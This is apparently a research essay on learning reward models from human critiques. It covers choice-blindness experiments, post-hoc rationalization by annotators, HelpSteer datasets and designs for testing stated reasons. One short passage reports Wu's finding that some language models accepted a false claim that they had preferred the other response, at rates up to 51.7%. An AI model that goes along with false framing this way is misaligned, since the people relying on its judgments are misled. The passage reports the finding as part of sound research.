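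For critiques, a natural anchor would be a remark that annotators make only when they are sure, such as "this advice is dangerous". "Great answer" would be less reliable, since annotators may write it out of politeness. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" button for a similar reason, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. One anchor was enough on Twitter because the model had a single latent variable, but a model with five qualities would need at least five.

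### Learning from the reasons people mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used people's explanations to learn the weights $w$ directly. Their main task was choosing mushrooms that differ in six known features, such as colour, smell and weight. Because the features are observed, there is no rotation problem and only the weights are unknown.

They added two kinds of information to ordinary comparisons. The first was a comparison of each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour. These comparisons had their own logit loss, weighted equally with the usual one. The second was a description of which features mattered, from which they inferred that the rest did not. For example, they swapped the two mushrooms' smells when someone preferred mushroom A and mentioned only its colour, and assumed that she would still prefer A. Swapping different combinations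 of five unmentioned features can produce up to 31 more comparisons from one. Each value of an unmentioned feature then appears equally often on the winning and losing sides, which pushes the feature's estimated weight towards zero.

In simulations, this combination learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than either addition alone, and plain comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also beat plain comparisons on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions that real people wrote.

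It is risky to infer that people don't care about something because their critique leaves it out, since people often fail to mention things they care about. The inference was safer in these experiments because Peng and colleagues gave the 36 participants in their user study a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and asked them to apply it. Reporting the terms of a formula is much easier than reporting one's own reasons. Writing descriptions did not significantly increase time or frustration, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed an increase.

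A critique model could use silence about tone more cautiously by letting the chance that an annotator mentions tone rise with the size of $w_k q_k$ for tone. But a long complaint about tone could then come from either a large difference or a large weight, and we would need repeated critiques from the same annotator to tell which.

### Pooling several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) already uses a similar joint likelihood in machine learning. It learns one reward function from comparisons, ratings, demonstrations of good behaviour, and "stops", in which a supervisor interrupts a poor attempt. Each type of feedback has its own equation, including a logit for comparisons and an ordered logit for ratings. Multiplying the resulting probabilities assumes that the types are independent given the reward, as a hybrid choice model assumes for choices and answers. It also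 means that nobody has to set each type's weight by hand.

Baur and colleagues tested the method on three grid puzzles and three simulated control tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the result of training on the true reward. Using all four types of feedback scored 100, 100 and 95 on the grids. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results scored 55 on one grid. But more types weren't always better. In a simulated moon landing, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four types together scored 94. When the total amount of feedback was held constant, a single informative type often scored highest on the grids.

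They also made one type of feedback noisier, or otherwise different from what the model assumed. On the two grids they report in detail, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when the faulty type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but when it was demonstrations, the model kept 38% on one grid and 50% on the other.

All of this feedback was simulated from a single reward, with separate errors for each type, so conditional independence held by construction. The failure with demonstrations may be the more relevant result for critiques, because it shows that a joint model can fail when it relies heavily on a type of feedback whose errors are modeled incorrectly. A critique coded into ten features adds ten terms to the likelihood, and the verdict adds only one, so mistaken assumptions about how annotators write could easily outweigh the evidence from their choices.

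## Critiques that justify a choice already made

An annotator who chooses first and explains afterwards may give reasons that had nothing to do with her choice. Suppose she prefers the second of two letters only because she read it last. When asked why, she notices that it is shorter and writes that she likes short letters. If many annotators do this, praise for brevity will correlate with choices of shorter letters, even though brevity did not influence any of those choices.

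### A concern with no effect on choice

Let $z$ be how much an annotator cares about brevity, with a variance of 1 across annotators, and let $U$ be the extra utility she gets from the shorter response. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat $U$ as observed. After choosing, she writes a critique that favours brevity to degree $c$:

$$U = \beta z + \varepsilon, \qquad c = z + e.$$

The concern has no effect on the choice, so $\beta = 0$. But the critique partly justifies the choice, so the errors $e$ and $\varepsilon$ have a covariance of 0.5. The covariance between critique and utility is then

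$$\text{Cov}(c, U) = \beta\,\text{Var}(z) + \text{Cov}(e, \varepsilon) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.$$

A model that assumes conditional independence sets $\text{Cov}(e, \varepsilon)$ to zero, so it attributes the whole covariance to the concern and estimates $\beta$ as 0.5.

Now suppose the annotators had also answered a question about brevity a week before they saw any letters. Their answers are $b = z + d$, where the error $d$ is unrelated to $\varepsilon$. The covariance between $b$ and $U$ is 0, which gives the correct estimate of $\beta$. The earlier answers also make the problem detectable. They and the critiques both have a loading of 1, so under conditional independence they should have the same covariance with utility, but the covariances are 0 and 0.5. A second critique written after the choice would not have helped if it shared the same error, because both covariances would be 0.5.

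Travel surveys have a similar problem when people adjust their attitudes to fit their habits. The effect could be stronger in critiques, because the annotator writes about a particular choice moments after making it.

### Reasons for choices people never made

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by nonexistent differences between the pairs.

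Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that this work was cited very often but that no research programme had continued it. They had developed the choice-blindness experiment to fill the gap, and the first results appeared in Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face, and sometimes had to explain their choice with the photograph in front of them. On three trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps. In most of the other cases they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

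According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations matched explanations of real choices in emotion, detail and confidence. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of certainty, specificity and complexity also found no significant difference. A developer therefore can't expect to pick out after-the-fact reasons by reading the critiques.

Detection rates vary a good deal between studies. Wu reports that people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps involving their own moral attitudes. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps at the time but reported more than half afterwards. Children in the same study usually pointed out half or more at the time.

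The gap between the adolescents' two figures could mean that many of them noticed and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In two experiments with 64 people, each participant made 30 choices, and after eight of them the computer displayed the rejected picture. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant said anything. The researchers conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. The results also depended strongly on how different the two pictures were.

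They call this evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. A person's pupils can respond to an unexpected picture without the person knowing that it is the wrong one. The groups were also small. In the first experiment, only 11 people supplied pupil data for swaps that they reported neither at the time nor afterwards. On the other side, Petter Johansson told the BPS that interviews after the 2005 study had ruled out reluctance to speak up, but people who kept quiet about a swap out of politeness may also be unwilling to admit later that they noticed it.

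The dispute matters less for critiques than for theories of self-knowledge. A participant who knows she is holding the wrong photograph and still explains why she chose it has given a false reason. An annotator who must fill in a text box before moving on to the next task is under similar pressure to write something.

The larger limitation is that swaps show that people can invent reasons, but may be weak evidence of how often they do. Someone who invents a reason for a choice she didn't make might still give the true reason for one she did. The lottery experiment by Fuławka and colleagues suggests that ordinary explanations contain information, since the reasons people gave for a pair of lotteries predicted other people's choices between them.

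### Swapped responses in preference annotation

Wu ran the choice-blindness experiment on the kind of task that produces training data for reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response, the words "You selected this response as the better one" and a request to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected.

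Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Other participants didn't mention a swap but wrote justifications that fitted the response they had originally chosen, which Wu treats as a sign of implicit memory. Such cases suggest a way to measure how much of a critique comes from the verdict. Let $a$ be how far critiques favour the chosen response because of the annotator's original reasons, and $\delta$ how far they favour whichever response she believes she chose. In ordinary data, a developer sees only the sum, $a + \delta$. On swapped trials, critiques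 favour the response the annotator originally chose by $a - \delta$. If the sum were 0.8 and the difference −0.4, then $a = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.6$, so three quarters of the apparent support for the choice would come from the verdict.

Wu's design would probably exaggerate $\delta$, because participants could see only one response while they wrote and had little choice but to discuss it. A fairer design would leave both responses on the screen and change only which one is marked as chosen. The page also gave no label such as "A" or "B", so participants could not compare it with their memory of clicking "A". Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they reached them through an incorrect action, which suggests that memory of the action is an important cue.

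Many of their preferences may also have been weak. The responses were at most 500 characters, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Annotators might miss far fewer swaps in HelpSteer3-Preference, where responses average about 1,700 characters and the annotators are specialists who check facts.

Wu also presents the result as a threat to the labels that reward models learn from, and shows that randomly reversing 10% of labels lowers a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, and the software records the choice before the annotator explains it, so undetected swaps are better evidence about critiques than about labels.

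The labels may also be unreliable if annotators form preferences on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new judgments are more accurate. But an annotator who had no settled preference is unlikely to have had a clear reason for their choice.

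Two studies looked at how annotators differ in their explanations. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) found that annotators who gave the same label often explained it differently, though it covered few people and used no significance tests. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiled eight annotators in two datasets and found characteristic habits. One annotator, for example, repeatedly used words such as "domain", "overlap" and "specific". Such habits make an annotator's explanations predictable, but an annotator could also invent explanations in a consistent way. Neither study tested whether the explanations were the real reasons for the labels.

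### When public datasets collected their text

The HelpSteer series is the main public source of human critiques for reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two responses, then chose between them and justified the choice. The later HelpSteer3 releases contain long feedback on single responses and short justifications of comparisons. *DesignPref* (2025), a dataset of preferences about visual design, is a clearer case of explanation after the fact. Thirteen of its 20 designers came back after the preference study, saw their earlier choices on 106 pairs of designs, and wrote 1,378 rationales for them.

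| Text | Writer | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference justifications | The person who chose | With the choice, after rating both responses |
| HelpSteer3 feedback on single responses | The person who rated the response | Opens with a grade for helpfulness; apparently before the comparison |
| HelpSteer3-Preference justifications | The person who chose | Opens with the verdict |
| DesignPref rationales | The person who chose | In a later study, with the choice on the screen |

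An annotator can weigh up both responses before she writes "Response 1 is better", so the order of her sentences isn't necessarily the order of her thoughts. But none of this text was clearly written before a judgment. The HelpSteer3 feedback comes closest, because the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer3-Preference list the ratings and explanations of single responses before the comparison. According to *HelpSteer3*, however, annotators assessed the two responses in sequence and could review both before they finalized the feedback. They may therefore already have had a favourite.

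The guidelines also required the comparison to be consistent with the helpfulness grades, so a critique that opens with a grade will agree with the choice to some extent, whatever the annotator's reasons were. When two responses seemed tied, annotators had to slightly prefer the shorter one, and a remark about length in such a case describes the rule they were following.

Instructions also affect what annotators mention. Under the guidelines for code, annotators had to consider whether responses contained enough comments, and 38% of justifications for code used words about length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines, but it may still reflect real preferences, since annotators who have to check comments may also start to care about them.

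In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators chose the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured what they read last. The justifications can't show which explanation is right if annotators are as unaware of the effect of position as the people with the stockings were. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for 24 factors in the justifications, but position was not among them. Friendliness and other aspects of style appeared in only 5.9% of justifications, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style in 1.4%, although earlier research had found that such factors substantially influence judgments. Wang and colleagues attribute these low figures to their instruction to focus on substance. But the figures would be just as low if style had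 influenced the annotators and they hadn't mentioned it.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the justifications. About 85% of the justifications gave the verdict in the first sentence, so they moved it to the end to make the model reason first. The best such model scored 88.1% on RewardBench when trained on full justifications and 90.0% when trained on the verdict alone. We would expect this result if many of the reasons were afterthoughts. It could equally be that learning to produce a hundred words of text distracts a model from the one word that gives the verdict. The dataset was also small, with only about 6,600 tasks.

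RM-NLHF and EnGRICH both use HelpSteer3's human critiques as the standard for a model's critiques. Li and colleagues write that such critiques reveal the key points that support a preference judgment. A point can support a judgment even if the annotator noticed it only after choosing. The critique "The law it quotes does not exist" is correct or incorrect regardless of what made her choose, and a model can learn from it to check citations. But it is much weaker evidence of how much the false citation mattered to her. After-the-fact reasons therefore do most harm when a developer uses critiques to estimate weights, as in the hybrid choice model of verdicts and critiques.

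### Critique first, or a separate critic

Asking for the critique before the choice adds almost no work if annotators already write one. Wu recommends a version of this, in which annotators must state explicit criteria before they commit to an answer. This order prevents them from justifying a verdict they have already recorded, but they may then choose whatever they have just argued for. In the brevity example, suppose the critique's error $e$ has a variance of 1 and is at first unrelated to utility, but each unit of it raises the utility of the shorter response by 0.5. The covariance between critique and utility is again 0.5, as is the estimate of $\beta$. Only a statement made well before the task, like the answer given a week earlier, has a good chance of avoiding both problems.

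Writing first may also change the choices. This seems to have happened in the survey by Baburajan and colleagues, where people who had to write about self-driving cars were less likely to choose a regular car. The change could be useful if a more careful choice better reflects what the annotator wants. But a reward model would then learn the preferences of people who have just written out their thoughts, which most chatbot users haven't done.

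Generative reward models already write their critiques before their verdicts, but this doesn't change the order in which people produced the training data. None of the datasets above compares human critiques written before and after the choice.

Another remedy is to take the critique from someone other than the person who chose, who has no reason to defend that choice. This normally doubles the number of annotators, but HelpSteer3 already has three to five for each task. The critic's errors must still be unrelated to the chooser's, and they would be related if both read the responses in the same order and favoured the second. Randomising the order separately for each annotator would prevent this.

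The usual practice of filtering critiques by agreement can undo the separation. For the main set of justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues selected one per task, from an annotator whose own verdict matched the overall verdict. A developer who wants independent critics would also have to keep critiques from annotators who disagreed with the overall verdict.

The chooser also shouldn't see the critique before choosing. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a rationale written by a language model changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was.

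A separate critic can help establish what is good or bad about a response, but we can't learn from her critique how much the chooser cares about brevity. Using separate critics therefore suits a reward model for people in general, but it can't supply the personal weights a developer would need to tailor answers to one user.

Language models could serve as cheap separate critics, although some of them also defend choices they didn't make. After 15 models had each chosen a response and explained why, Wu told them they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer gave only its choice, without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Developers who ask models for critiques should therefore avoid telling them which response won.

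### Randomized order and correlated errors

Developers could also randomize the order, with half of the annotators writing before they choose and half afterwards. The only drawback is a smaller sample for each order. If the critiques written first were free of the shared error, the covariance between critiques and utility would differ by 0.5 between the two groups in the example. With variances of 1 for the utility and for both errors, and 200 annotators in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.15. A real study would need more people, because developers can infer only the sign of a noisy utility from a verdict.

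Finding no difference between the two orders would be harder to interpret. As shown above, justifying a choice and choosing to fit a critique each produced a covariance of 0.5, so the two orders could look identical even when neither is trustworthy. A third group that only chooses would show whether writing a critique first changes the choices, and questions asked a week earlier would measure the concern independently.

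The form of the question is also worth randomizing, because it can affect the explanations people give. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people who ranked two responses explained the differences between them, while people who rated responses mostly explained why each one was good. These practices are standard in survey research but have only been proposed for reward models.

A developer with existing data might prefer to fix the problem without new annotation, by letting the errors in critiques and choices correlate in the model and estimating their covariance, $\rho$. But as in attitude surveys, the data determine only the sum of $\beta$ and $\rho$, here 0.5, unless the developer also has the earlier answers or an observed characteristic that affects the choice only through the concern. Reading on a small phone might not qualify, because it could also affect the choice directly by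 making long responses tiring to scroll through.

The extra latent variable that Budziński and Czajkowski propose fits this problem better, because the shared error is in the words of the critique, not in the concern itself. The variable would represent the annotator's tendency to praise whatever she chose. Neither remedy appears in the reward-model papers above, and both depend more on untested assumptions than the changes to data collection do.

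### Editing the feature that annotators criticized

The most convincing test of a stated reason is to change the text rather than rely on the annotator's account. If annotators say they rejected a letter because it cites a nonexistent law, a developer can correct only the citation and see whether preferences change.

In the boiler example, letter A was better on correctness by 1 unit and worse on tone by 1 unit, with weights of 2 and 1. Its reward gap over letter B was 1, so 73% of annotators should prefer it. Correcting B's citation makes the letters equally correct, so the gap becomes −1 and A's share falls to 27%. If annotators had complained about the citation but it hadn't affected their choice, A's share would stay at 73%. With 20 new annotators for each version of B, a fall that large would be more than three times its standard error. Smaller effects require many more annotators to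 detect. If the edit lowered the gap only from 1 to 0.5, A's share would be 62%, and an 80% chance of finding a significant difference would require nearly 300 annotators per version.

Using new annotators is safer than using the original ones. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, so the original annotators might stay with A out of attachment. Or they might switch to B because the citation they named as its fault has been fixed. A control version of B, with an equally large edit to something nobody mentioned, would show how much preferences change after any edit.

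If editing a feature of a response changes which response people prefer, that feature matters to them on average, though a particular annotator may not have had it in mind when she chose. A reward model that scores each response the same way for everyone needs the average effect.

The edits in HelpSteer3 come closest to such a test. Separate annotators edited 14,461 responses to address the feedback on them, and Wang and colleagues used the results to train models that revise responses. They did not use the edits to check the reasons behind earlier comparisons, and the data are poorly suited to that. Each edit responded to 2.3 pieces of feedback on average, so it usually changed several things at once, and edits to code made responses about 780 characters longer. In the early stages, many editors also ignored the feedback and changed what they disliked, and some of those tasks had to be redone.

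A developer would need narrower edits, but only for a sample of pairs with common complaints, such as false facts, excessive length or a cold tone. The results would also test Peng and colleagues' assumption in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* that swapping features people hadn't mentioned wouldn't change their preferences.
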